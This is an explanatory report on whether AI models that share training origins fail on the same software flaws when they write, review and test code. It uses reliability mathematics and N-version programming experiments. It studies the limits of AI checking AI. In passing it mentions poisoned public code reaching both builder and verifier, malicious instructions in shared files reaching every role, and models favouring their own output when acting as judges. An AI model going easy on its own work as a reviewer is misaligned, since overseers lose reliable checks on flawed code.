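# Correlated errors when AI models from shared sources build, defend and test software

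## Why software security relies on checks that fail separately

Software security means keeping programs from doing things their owners never meant to allow, such as showing one customer's records to another. No single step does this reliably, so organisations use several in sequence. Someone writes the code, someone else reviews it before release, and a third person tests or attacks the result. Later steps can catch flaws that earlier ones missed, but this works less well the more often the steps miss the same flaws.

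AI models do a growing share of the work of building, defending and testing software. Here, a builder writes or changes the software, a defender reviews, hardens or monitors it, and a tester writes tests or searches for exploitable flaws. Each can be a model or a person, and defenders and testers can also be other tools. "Verifier" means either a defender or a tester. The models in these roles often come from the same company or learned from much the same public code. If these shared origins make them err on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent, their errors are correlated, and each added check removes fewer flaws than its own catch rate suggests.

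### A missing ownership check

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that will serve throughout. A web application stores invoices and shows each one at an address that contains its number. The code behind that address, called a route, checks that the visitor has logged in, then fetches and returns the invoice with that number. It doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the visitor's account, so any customer who changes the number in the address can read someone else's invoice. The fix is one extra condition in the database query.

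The builder, the defender and the tester each have a chance to notice the flaw. The builder could ask who owns the invoice while writing the query. The defender could ask the same question when reading the change, although nothing on the page looks wrong, because the login check is there, the query is well formed, and the flaw is a missing condition. The tester could expose the flaw by logging in as one customer and requesting another customer's invoice, but a tester who tries only a logged-in visitor and a logged-out one gets the expected result both times. All three need to know that invoices are private to an account, and the route does not contain that information. Duarte and colleagues point out that identical code would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents.

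In November 2025, a flaw of this kind broke the anonymity of peer review on OpenReview, a platform that many machine-learning conferences use. Outsiders could find out who wrote and reviewed over 10,000 papers. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

Duarte and colleagues also measured how hard such flaws are to find. They collected 30 published cases from 25 open-source applications. CodeQL and Semgrep, two programs that scan code against fixed rules, reported none of them. An AI agent with no procedure to follow found 3. The same model found 19 when the ABSENTIA software led it through each application route by route and made it write down what a route ought to guarantee before judging the code. This directed search also produced false alarms, and a second model confirmed only about half of everything it reported. Since the model was the same in both searches,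 the increase from 3 to 19 shows that what a verifier misses depends on how people use it as well as on where it came from.

### The arithmetic of layered checks

Suppose the builder leaves an access flaw in 10% of routes, and the defender and the tester each miss 20% of the flaws in front of them. Out of 1,000 routes, 100 have the flaw and the defender misses 20. If the tester's misses have nothing to do with the defender's, the tester misses a fifth of those 20, and 4 flawed routes reach users:

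$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.20 = 0.004 = 0.4\%$$

If the tester misses exactly the flaws that the defender missed, all 20 get through, which is 2% of routes and five times as many as if the two failed independently. The tester has then contributed nothing, even though it would still show an 80% catch rate when measured alone. If the tester misses half of the defender's 20, 10 flawed routes remain, or 1%.

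The calculation also makes a second assumption that is easier to overlook, which is that the 20% miss rate holds for this particular builder's flaws. Suppose someone measured that rate on flaws other people planted, but each verifier misses 40% of this builder's flaws. Then 1.6% of routes go out flawed even if the two verifiers' misses are unrelated. Overlap can therefore do harm both between verifiers and between the builder and either verifier. The probability models in the next section express both kinds of overlap as a covariance.

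### How far AI models fill each role

Building software has shifted to AI more than defending or testing it has. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, in which 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly, 68% used them daily, and 31% used Anthropic's Claude Code as their main AI coding tool. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched 180 million public repositories and counted over 320,000 agent-attributed commits (saved changes) a month, a lower bound because many agents leave no mark. *Agentic Much?* (2026) puts the adoption of coding agents among GitHub projects at 22% to 29% in February 2026. Large AI companies report higher shares for their own code. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to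 EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company as of May.

AI code review is spreading more slowly than AI code writing, at least in public. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting acceptance. Only 8.8% of them received an identifiable AI review, usually from the same product that wrote the change. Same-product reviews appeared on 208,145 pull requests, and reviews from a different product appeared on 45,269. There is strong pressure to automate more of the review step. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that coding agents create a bottleneck at review, with longer review times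 and more revisions.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. Based on past claude.ai incidents, the company estimates that reviewing every change this way would have stopped about a third of the bugs responsible before release. It says the reviewer has caught mistakes that its engineers missed, so this is largely a catch rate for human errors. The company does not give the catch rate for Claude's own errors, which is the figure required for the calculation above.

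In testing, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in other organisations' software within weeks. By this one company's account, then, models from one family build, defend and test software, though not all on the same code.

### How a model acquires its habits

A language model is a statistical function that predicts the next piece of a text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers adjust it on an enormous collection of writing and code until its predictions fit. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the code is public and open-source. One dataset, The Stack, began as 6 terabytes of source files in 358 programming languages, and another, The Pile, includes 95 gigabytes from GitHub. The model is likely to reproduce patterns that are frequent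 in its training data, whether or not they are safe. If many public examples check the login and then fetch a record by its number, without checking whether the user is allowed to see that record, a model will tend to write invoice routes the same way.

The same predictions plausibly affect how the model reads code. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual article on AI in the three roles, Ghanem (2026) argues that if a model tends to write a flawed pattern, it also rates that pattern as unlikely to be wrong and so tends not to flag it. This is the central mechanism in the case for correlated errors, but it is a theoretical prediction that needs testing.

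After pre-training, developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller, selected dataset. OpenAI made Codex, an early coding model, by fine-tuning a version of its general model GPT-3 on 159 gigabytes of Python code. Two models fine-tuned from the same base can therefore have different specialities but still share tendencies from pre-training. Developers then use alignment training, in which people or other models score the model's answers and the training shifts it towards answers that score well. This influences when a model refuses, how readily it criticises and what it treats as a finished job. Ji and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers often trained coding models to meet benchmarks for working code, but seldom benchmarks for security. An invoice route that returns the right invoice can meet a benchmark for working code even if it lacks the ownership check.

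Finally, a company deploys the model inside a product. The surrounding software, or harness, gives the model standing instructions, retrieves files and documentation, and lets it run tools. Errors can also enter at this stage. If a project's style guide contains a sample route without an ownership check, every model that retrieves the guide works from the same bad example.

### Six ways to share origins

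Ghanem sorts the overlaps between two roles into six kinds.

- Data. The builder and the verifier may have learned from overlapping public code, documentation and vulnerability databases. They then have similar expectations of normal code, and anyone who plants poisoned examples in public sources can reach both.
- Model lineage. Two models may descend from the same base weights, the numbers that training sets, or may both have learned from the outputs of one teacher model, a practice called distillation. Ghanem expects near-identical error profiles from such relatives, and expects inputs that fool one to fool the other.
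- Training procedure and vendor. Models from one company tend to go through the same reinforcement and safety-training data and the same evaluations. Ghanem associates this with models favouring their own output when they act as judges, and with common habits in what they refuse or harden. (A common vendor also means that one outage can stop every role at once, which is a different kind of failure.)
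- Toolchain and context. The roles may run in the same harness, with the same prompts, retrieved documents and scanners. A malicious instruction in a file that all of them read then reaches all of them.
- Method of verification. A language model judges code by learned patterns, a static analyser by fixed rules, a proof checker by logic. Two learned checks can have a blind spot in common that a rule or a proof lacks, provided the rule or proof covers that sort of flaw at all. CodeQL and Semgrep use fixed rules instead of a language model's learned patterns, and they still reported none of the 30 access-control flaws.
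- What the check compares the code with. Whatever decides whether behaviour is correct is called the oracle. It might be the model's own expectation, a written specification, or the need that the system exists to meet. If the specification for the invoice page reads only "users must log in", the flawed route satisfies it, and adding more verifiers who consult the same sentence changes nothing.

Ghanem describes sharing as "graded, not binary", so buying from two companies may provide only partial independence. A second vendor brings a different training and alignment procedure and usually a different lineage, but the public data stay largely the same, and the harness and specification may not change at all. Product names are even weaker evidence of independence because, as Selvanayagam and Ghaleb note, different products can run on the same underlying model, and a single product can run several.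 Ghanem predicts that vendor labels will be poor predictors of correlated failure compared with measured overlap in data, lineage and training. The article doesn't measure this, but Ghanem writes that the prediction would be refuted if vendor identity alone accounted for most of the variation between pairs of models.

### The older argument about monoculture

Worries about common origins in computing predate language models. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) raised them about operating systems when Microsoft Windows had 94% of the American consumer market. It argued that redundancy protects against random faults but does little against an attack that spreads from machine to machine, because spare computers with the same vulnerability fall to the same worm. Only a mix of systems limits the damage. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021)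 showed mathematically that when many decision-makers adopt one algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each would have used alone. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to systems that only share components. It tested this by measuring the ratio of how often every system failed the same person to how often that would happen if the failures were independent. Common training data reliably raised the ratio on three datasets. Results for common foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks, were mixed and varied significantly with the method of adaptation, so it shouldn't be assumed that a common base always produces common failures.

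These arguments also address different situations from the one in this report. Geer and colleagues wrote about many machines running the same software, and Bommasani and colleagues about many systems making predictions about the same people. A builder and a verifier do different tasks. A model that omits the ownership check while concentrating on making an invoice page work might well notice the omission when asked specifically to look for it.

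### The three-role hypothesis

In a July 2026 article, Ghanem proposes that builder, defender and tester fail together when they come from the same origins. Ghanem calls this a hypothesis, reports no new experiment, and acknowledges that nobody had yet measured the effect across all three roles. The testable part concerns one builder and one learned verifier with shared origins. Ghanem predicts that flaws will escape this pair more often than if the two failed independently, and that the excess will be largest for flaws of meaning, like the invoice route, rather than flaws of form. The prediction fails if the escape rate for such pairs is statistically indistinguishable from the rate expected under independent failure across all classes of flaw.

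An excess of joint failures would not establish the cause. Some cases are hard for everyone, and Knight and Leveson found in the 1980s that human programmers who worked separately also failed on the same inputs. To attribute the excess to shared origins, an experimenter has to show that the failures of related models overlap more than those of unrelated models of similar skill on the same cases. Public records cannot settle this because they rarely identify which model did the work and do not show which changes were flawed. For these reasons, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could not assess shared failures even with a quarter of a million AI-reviewed changes. They propose planting known defects in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model and an independent one.

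## Probability models of two roles failing together

The invoice-route calculation used a single miss rate for every flaw, so the overlap between two roles' failures had to be assumed. Reliability researchers in the 1980s found a way to derive it by letting the chance of failure vary from case to case. The overlap then depends on whether the same cases tend to be hard for both roles.

### From error rates to an escape rate

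A case x is one piece of work, such as a request for an invoice page or a change to a login form. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw on case x, and let t(x) be the chance that the verifier misses that flaw if it is there. Both are difficulty functions, which give the probability that a role fails on a given case. They are probabilities because a language model given the same request twice can write a safe route once and a flawed one the next time.

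Suppose the builder errs on case x with probability b(x) and the verifier misses an error there with probability t(x). If these failures are independent on any given case, a flaw escapes on case x with probability b(x) × t(x). The overall escape rate is E[b·t], the average of this product over all cases, weighted by how often each case occurs in practice.

The usual shortcut is to measure the builder's average error rate and the verifier's average miss rate, then multiply them to get E[b]·E[t]. The gap between the two is the covariance:

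$$\text{Cov}(b,t) = E\big[(b - E[b])(t - E[t])\big] = E[b \cdot t] - E[b]\,E[t]$$

Rearranging gives the formula on which the rest of the subject depends:

$$P_{\text{escape}} = E[b \cdot t] = E[b]\,E[t] + \text{Cov}(b,t)$$

The covariance is positive if the verifier tends to miss more than usual on the cases where the builder errs more than usual, and negative if it tends to miss less than usual on those cases. If either function has the same value for every case, the covariance is zero and the shortcut is exact.

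Ghanem divides the true escape rate by the rate that independence predicts and calls the result the coincident-failure ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{E[b \cdot t]}{E[b]\,E[t]} = 1 + \frac{\text{Cov}(b,t)}{E[b]\,E[t]}$$

A ratio of 1 means the two roles fail independently, and a higher ratio means more flaws escape than their separate error rates predict.

### One builder, two verifiers

Suppose 90% of cases are routine and 10% are hard. The builder introduces a flaw in 1% of routine cases and 30% of hard ones. The original verifier misses 10% of flaws in routine cases and 80% in hard ones. The averages are

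$$E[b] = 0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.039$$

$$E[t] = 0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.17$$

The product rule predicts that 0.039 × 0.17 = 0.66% of cases will end in an escaped flaw. The true figure is

$$E[b \cdot t] = 0.9 \times 0.01 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.30 \times 0.80 = 0.0249 = 2.49\%$$

The covariance is therefore 1.83 percentage points and the coincident-failure ratio is about 3.8.

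Now replace this verifier with one that misses 18% of flaws in routine cases and 8% in hard ones. Its average miss rate is also 17%, so a test that reported only the average couldn't tell the two apart. But escapes fall to 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.08 = 0.40%, and the ratio falls to about 0.6. The same figures per 10,000 cases are:

| | Routine | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
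| Flaws the builder introduces | 90 | 300 | 390 |
| Original verifier's miss rate | 10% | 80% | 17% |
| Flaws that escape the original verifier | 9 | 240 | 249 |
| Replacement's miss rate | 18% | 8% | 17% |
| Flaws that escape the replacement | 16 | 24 | 40 |

The 17% is an average over cases, but more than three quarters of the builder's flaws are in the hard tenth. The original verifier therefore misses 64% of the flaws this builder produces, and the replacement misses 10%.

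A lower ratio doesn't always mean that fewer flaws escape. A third verifier with a 50% chance of missing any given flaw would have a ratio of 1 and let through 195 flaws, fewer than the original verifier, even though its average miss rate would be almost three times as high. If that chance were 70%, the ratio would still be 1, but 273 flaws would escape and the original would be the better choice.

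The ratio also depends on the mix of work. If 30% of cases were hard instead of 10%, the builder and the original verifier would have a ratio of 2.4, even though neither had changed. The ratio is 1 within the routine cases and within the hard cases, so all of the covariance comes from mixing the two groups.

### Why separate teams still fail together

The model grew out of a scheme for making software reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that their mistakes will be unrelated, and the system takes the majority answer. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why separate teams can't be expected to make unrelated mistakes.

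They treated writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. Let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x. If two teams work in complete isolation, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

A variance can't be negative, so on average two isolated teams fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and more often unless every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected under independence.

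If one program fails on an input, the input was probably a difficult one, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams that wrote them never communicated. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of flight-control software, for which landing in severe wind shear is much harder to program correctly than level flight in calm air.

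The effect can be large even when programs seldom fail. Eckhardt and Lee worked through an invented population in which the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000 and nearly 99% of inputs caused no failures. Getting the failure rate of the majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but it took seventeen in their model. They had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs in practice, so the seventeen illustrates the mechanism and isn't an estimate for any real system.

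*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a smaller made-up example in which a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs and two programs fail together on 0.37%. Independent failures would coincide on only 0.0034%, so the ratio ρ is about 110. The maximum possible ratio depends on the error rates, so this doesn't show that the programs' failures are much more strongly linked than those of the builder and verifier, whose ratio is 3.8. Two roles can't fail together more often than either fails alone, so ρ can't exceed 1 divided by the larger of their average error rates. That maximum is 172 for the two programs and 5.9 for the builder and verifier.

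Eckhardt and Lee's guarantee need not hold for a builder and a verifier, because it requires both programs to have the same difficulty function, which turns the covariance into a variance. Writing code and checking code are different tasks, so even a single model that does both has two difficulty functions, and their covariance could have either sign. According to Ghanem, the covariance can't be negative if neither b nor t falls as some common underlying difficulty rises. For any two cases, b and t are then both at least as high for the harder one, so the difference in b times the difference in t is never negative. The average of that product over random pairs of cases is twice the covariance. The original verifier in the worked example meets this condition, but the replacement doesn't. Whether real builders and verifiers meet it is an empirical question.

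### Methods chosen to differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped the assumption that both teams work in the same way. Under forced diversity, a manager might require the teams to use different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the chance that both programs fail is E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). If the inputs that are hard under one method are easy under the other, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If, for every input, at least one method always gets it right, the two programs never fail together, however often each fails alone.

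Negative covariance is much harder to achieve in practice than in theory. According to the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation when they applied their model to programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment with human programmers. They found a negative correlation in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but the review describes that case as rather contrived. It also concludes that nobody at the time could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. A second method that differs usefully from the first may also be worse, in which case using the better method twice can still give fewer joint failures.

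### From pairs of programs to pairs of checks

In the original models, two programs do the same job. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to two ways of finding faults in one program, which is much closer to a defender and a tester. The cases are now faults instead of inputs, and θ_A(i) is the chance that method A fails to find fault i. Applying one method twice leaves E[θ_A²] of the faults undetected, which is never less than (E[θ_A])². The faults that survive the first pass tend to be hard for that method to find, so the second pass finds fewer of them than the method's average detection rate suggests. For two different methods, the product rule is again too optimistic or too pessimistic depending on the covariance.

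They illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling software. Students learned either to check code by reading it or to test it by running it, then looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. The analysis used 27 checkers and 36 testers. In one program the covariance was slightly positive (0.0040), so checking plus testing would miss 19.9% of the faults, against 19.4% under independence. In the other it was negative (−0.0381), and the combination would miss 17.9%, against 21.7% under independence. In that program, 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the checkers missed.

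With both programs pooled, one round of each method would miss 18.9% of the faults, two rounds of checking 24.4%, and two rounds of testing 30.6%. These figures are calculated from separate miss rates, because each student used only one method and nobody ran the two in sequence. Sixteen faults are too few to say much about checking and testing in general. But the difficulty functions come from real people's results, and they show that the covariance between the same two methods can change sign from one program to the next.

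Littlewood and colleagues also proved a more general result: if two rounds of method A would be exactly as effective as two rounds of method B, then one round of each is at least as effective as two rounds of either. The combination can do worse when the methods are not equally effective. When they recalculated the railway figures for a hypothetical program with a different mix of faults, two rounds of testing did slightly better than the combination (19.2% missed against 19.4%), even though the covariance was negative, because testing was so much better than the other method on that mix.

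The worked example extends in the same way to a builder, a defender and a tester. With only the original verifier, 2.49% of cases end in an escaped flaw. Adding another verifier with the same difficulty function lowers this only to 1.93%, although the product rule predicts 0.11%. Adding the replacement alongside the original lowers it to 0.21%. Each added verifier catches 83% of flaws on average. These figures also depend on the verifiers failing independently on any given case.

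### Common difficulty or shared origin

The worked example leaves out where the original verifier came from. Its hard cases could involve permission rules so intricate that most people and most models get them wrong, or a pattern that one model family learned badly and everyone else handles well. The ratio is 3.8 either way, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended the models to teams that are not fully isolated. They introduced common influences, which are events that vary unpredictably and affect both sides, such as an error in the specification. In the notation for a builder and a verifier, with E for the common influence, their formula gains a third term:

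$$P_{\text{escape}} = E[b]\,E[t] + \text{Cov}(b,t) + E\big[\text{Cov}(b_E, t_E \mid X)\big]$$

The extra term is the covariance that remains after the case is fixed. Take one invoice route, and suppose that half of all projects have a style guide whose sample code lacks the ownership check. With that guide, the builder omits the check 50% of the time, and a verifier that reads the same guide misses the omission 90% of the time. Without that guide, the builder omits the check 10% of the time and the verifier misses the omission 30% of the time. The average rates are 30% and 60%, and multiplying them gives an escape rate of 18%. The true rate is 24%, and the difference of 6 percentage points is the covariance due to the guide.

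Once a company has chosen two particular models, their training no longer varies, so its effects are already inside b and t, not in this third term. Salako and Strigini make the same point about programmers, who can share "mental blind spots" without ever communicating if they had similar schooling and reference books. The probability model represents these blind spots as cases that are difficult for both programmers. Cov(b,t) therefore mixes the difficulty of the problem with the effect of common origins, and measuring it more precisely for one pair of models won't separate the two.

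Comparing the original verifier with an unrelated one of equal ability can show how many of the joint failures could be due to shared origins. Suppose the original verifier comes from the builder's own family and lets through 249 of the builder's 390 flaws. Independence predicted 66, so the ratio is 3.8 and the excess is 183 flaws. Suppose the unrelated verifier misses 12% of flaws in routine cases and 62% in hard ones, which again averages 17%. It would let through about 197 of the 390, a ratio of 3.0 and an excess of 131. Only the difference of 52 flaws could be due to shared origins, which is less than a third of the related pair's excess.

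Even the figure of 52 depends on the two verifiers being equally good at both easy and hard problems. Salako and Strigini describe an ideal version of this comparison, called decoupling, which replaces a common influence with two separate ones drawn from the same distribution and leaves each side's own error rates unchanged. They say the main challenge is keeping everything else equal. Two models from different companies can have the same average miss rate even though one is better at hard problems. A stronger design would use builders and verifiers from both families and test every combination. A verifier that is weak on hard cases will miss more hard flaws from every builder, whereas shared origin should make each verifier relatively worse on flaws from its own family's builder.

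The choice of comparison flaws matters for the same reason. Ghanem also describes the ratio as the verifier's miss rate on the builder's own flaws divided by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. The two definitions agree only if the planted flaws are spread over cases in the same proportions as the cases themselves. The ratio is then 64% divided by 17%, or 3.8 again. If the planted flaws came from human programmers who struggle with the same hard cases, the original verifier would miss 64% of those too, and the ratio would be 1. That comparison would be valid, but it removes common difficulty and so measures something different from the covariance formula.

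### Would a model miss the flaws it tends to write?

The case for expecting shared origins to have an effect beyond that of common difficulty relies on Ghanem's argument that a model tends not to flag the flawed patterns it tends to write. This argument has a gap. Writing code depends on the probability of that code given the task, while reviewing it depends on the probability of answering "this is flawed" given the code and a request to look for flaws. The same weights produce both probabilities, but both can be high. Public text includes a lot of careless code and a lot of writing about what is wrong with such code, and a model can learn from both.

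An experiment in *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) suggests that models find some security flaws easier to recognise than to avoid. Blain and Noiseux had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write programs for security-sensitive tasks. They then used a mathematical solver to find programs with a provable vulnerability, such as code that reserves memory for n items without checking whether the size calculation overflows. When the models were asked to review the security of 89 of these programs, each checking its own, they identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. The rate ranged from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. Telling the models to follow security best practices while writing had reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

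Blain and Noiseux report no flawless programs as controls, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. There were fewer than 20 programs per model, the models are old, and both researchers are founders of a company whose analysis tool the paper features. More importantly here, the result doesn't show whether the ratio is above 1, because the models missed 21% of the flaws in their own work and there is no matching figure for other models' work. If they missed 10% of comparable flaws in others' work, the ratio would be 2.1, even though they recognized most of their own flaws. A model that reviews better than it writes has a lower t overall, but correlation depends on which cases it still misses.

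Other results also partly support each side. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) reports that models write insecure code with high confidence and repeat it across samples, as Ghanem's argument requires. But it also presents a method that compares how probable a language model finds a finished program's text in the context of a security review and in the context of a style review. Across 63,684 programs from 12 models, this comparison picked out the secure program among a model's candidates in 74% of cases. The method needs no internal access to the model that wrote the code, so the result shows that language models hold information about such flaws, but not that a builder notices its own. *SecReason* (2026) includes an example in which a model's unassisted review of its own code failed, though one example cannot show how often this happens.

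Evidence from testing is similarly mixed. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, found that test suites built mainly with language models missed bugs in human-written programs much more often than bugs in model-written ones, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply shared blind spots. They also found that models' solutions easily passed tests the same models had written. Neither finding isolates the effect of shared origin, because the human bugs were more varied and may just have been harder to catch, and the models' own tests were weak in general, often detecting fewer than 60% of faulty programs.

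The argument is probably strongest for flaws of meaning, where Ghanem expects the largest excess. A model asked about security can spot a forgotten overflow check, because the rule is the same in every program. But a model that assumes invoices are shared documents will omit the ownership check when it writes the route, and will miss the omission even in a careful review. If so, b and t would rise together for some classes of flaw and hardly at all for others, and a single ratio for all flaws would hide the difference. The railway data give some support for measuring by class. When Littlewood and colleagues sorted the faults into two types, nearly all of the covariance between checking and testing came from the difference between the types, with almost none within each type.

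## Experiments with many programs written to one specification

Eckhardt and Lee modelled N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs to one specification and a majority vote decides the output. With three programs, the vote fails only when at least two of them fail on the same input. If each program fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, that happens on about 3 inputs in a million. Engineers have used two-program versions in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling, where safety depends partly on whether separately written programs fail independently.

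### Twenty-seven students and a million inputs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first experiment designed to test the assumption. In it, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program to the same specification without discussing it. The program was a simple anti-missile system that read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and combined the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 true-or-false outputs, and a program failed on an input if it crashed or if any output differed from that of a reference program.

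Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, because a single set might have filtered out the faults that several programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight programs failed on two of those.

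To see how many coincidences independence would produce, let p_i be the share of inputs on which program i fails. The chances that no program fails on an input, that exactly one does, and that at least two do are

$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i}(1-p_j), \qquad P_m = 1 - P_0 - P_1$$

Over T inputs, independence predicts μ = T·P_m coincident failures. If K is the observed number, then

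$$z = \frac{K - \mu}{\sqrt{T P_m (1 - P_m)}}$$

is the distance between observation and prediction in standard deviations. A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and Knight and Leveson got 100.51. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number at 127, so there were about ten times as many coincidences as independence allows.

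About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program, and in a preliminary analysis all of these common faults turned up at both universities. One was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. This fault made one program fail 231 tests and a second program fail 37, all of which were among the 231.

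Programs with apparently different logical errors also tended to fail on the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that this happened because some inputs are hard to handle correctly in several parts of the solution at once.

The program's structure may have added to the overlap. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) explains this by error masking. The launch program combines many conditions with "or", so a wrong value for one condition often doesn't change the output. Suppose two unrelated errors each arise on 1% of inputs, and the other conditions hide both errors on the same 90% of inputs. Each error is then visible on 0.1% of inputs and both are visible on 0.001%, which is ten times what their visible rates would predict if they were independent. Bishop estimates that masking could raise coincident failures in this program by a factor of ten to a hundred.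 The coincident-failure ratio from the previous section is within that range, at about 36, because the published counts show that an average pair of the 27 programs failed together on 13 inputs per million, where independence predicts 0.36.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had measured careless classroom programming. They considered the problem too small, the testing inadequate and the development process undisciplined. They pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, in which six teams wrote flight-control software. It revealed 82 faults before acceptance testing, including only one identical pair. One more identical pair was found afterwards.

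In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams little room to differ. Their strongest reply was a NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which the researchers also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. That experiment used a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics was among its researchers.

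The critics were partly right about the development process, though. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment that had stricter communication rules, much more testing and fewer common faults. Voting among three programs cut the average failure rate about 13-fold in that experiment, compared with only 4-fold in the NASA experiment. Better development seems to reduce the number of common failures without making the remaining failures independent.

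Bishop also found that specifications were the major cause of common faults across the early experiments. In one German experiment, 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, but specification faults made up 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Knight and Leveson denied that specification faults explained their own result, because they had rewritten the specification after an earlier team ran into its ambiguities. The common faults they describe support their claim, since these look like mistakes in geometry and numerical analysis.

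### Several ordinary programs or one good one

Voting can still help when failures are correlated. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated that the average program in the 1986 experiment failed on about 700 inputs per million. The average group of three failed on 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on about one input per million.

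In 1997, Les Hatton asked whether the money for several versions would be better spent on one very good version. He concluded that several ordinary versions are the better choice, because even the best development methods improve a single program by less than voting does, and that their advantage grows as the required reliability rises. Littlewood and colleagues disputed that the advantage grows. In the NASA data, voting cut failures 64-fold under operating conditions in which single programs failed on 0.64% of inputs, but only about 2-fold under conditions in which they failed on 0.004%. In the 1986 data, the trend was roughly the opposite when the worst programs were removed one at a time. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and Littlewood and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to tell in advance which trend will apply.

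### The 1986 specification given to coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. They gave the original specification to five agent products (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running 23 models between them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each combination of product and model wrote one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, for a total of 69 configurations. Twelve of these produced no usable program, five programs crashed, and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests. The other 48 were then run on the million inputs.

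Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, including every admitted program from Codex, while the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. On 429 inputs, two or more programs failed, compared with 115.36 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.20). Within each language, too, failures were not independent.

Ron and colleagues then compared the programs in pairs. If two programs fail on F_i and F_j of T inputs and share O of those failures, the correlation between their failures is

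$$\varphi = \frac{T \cdot O - F_i F_j}{\sqrt{F_i F_j (T - F_i)(T - F_j)}}$$

A φ of 1 means both programs in a pair fail on exactly the same inputs, and a φ near 0 means their failures overlap about as much as chance predicts. φ is undefined if either program never fails, which leaves 210 pairs. Of the 52 pairs from the same agent product, 34 (65%) had a φ of exactly 1, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different products (55%). Changing the programming language didn't prevent the overlap either, since 81 of the 146 pairs written in different languages had a φ of 1.

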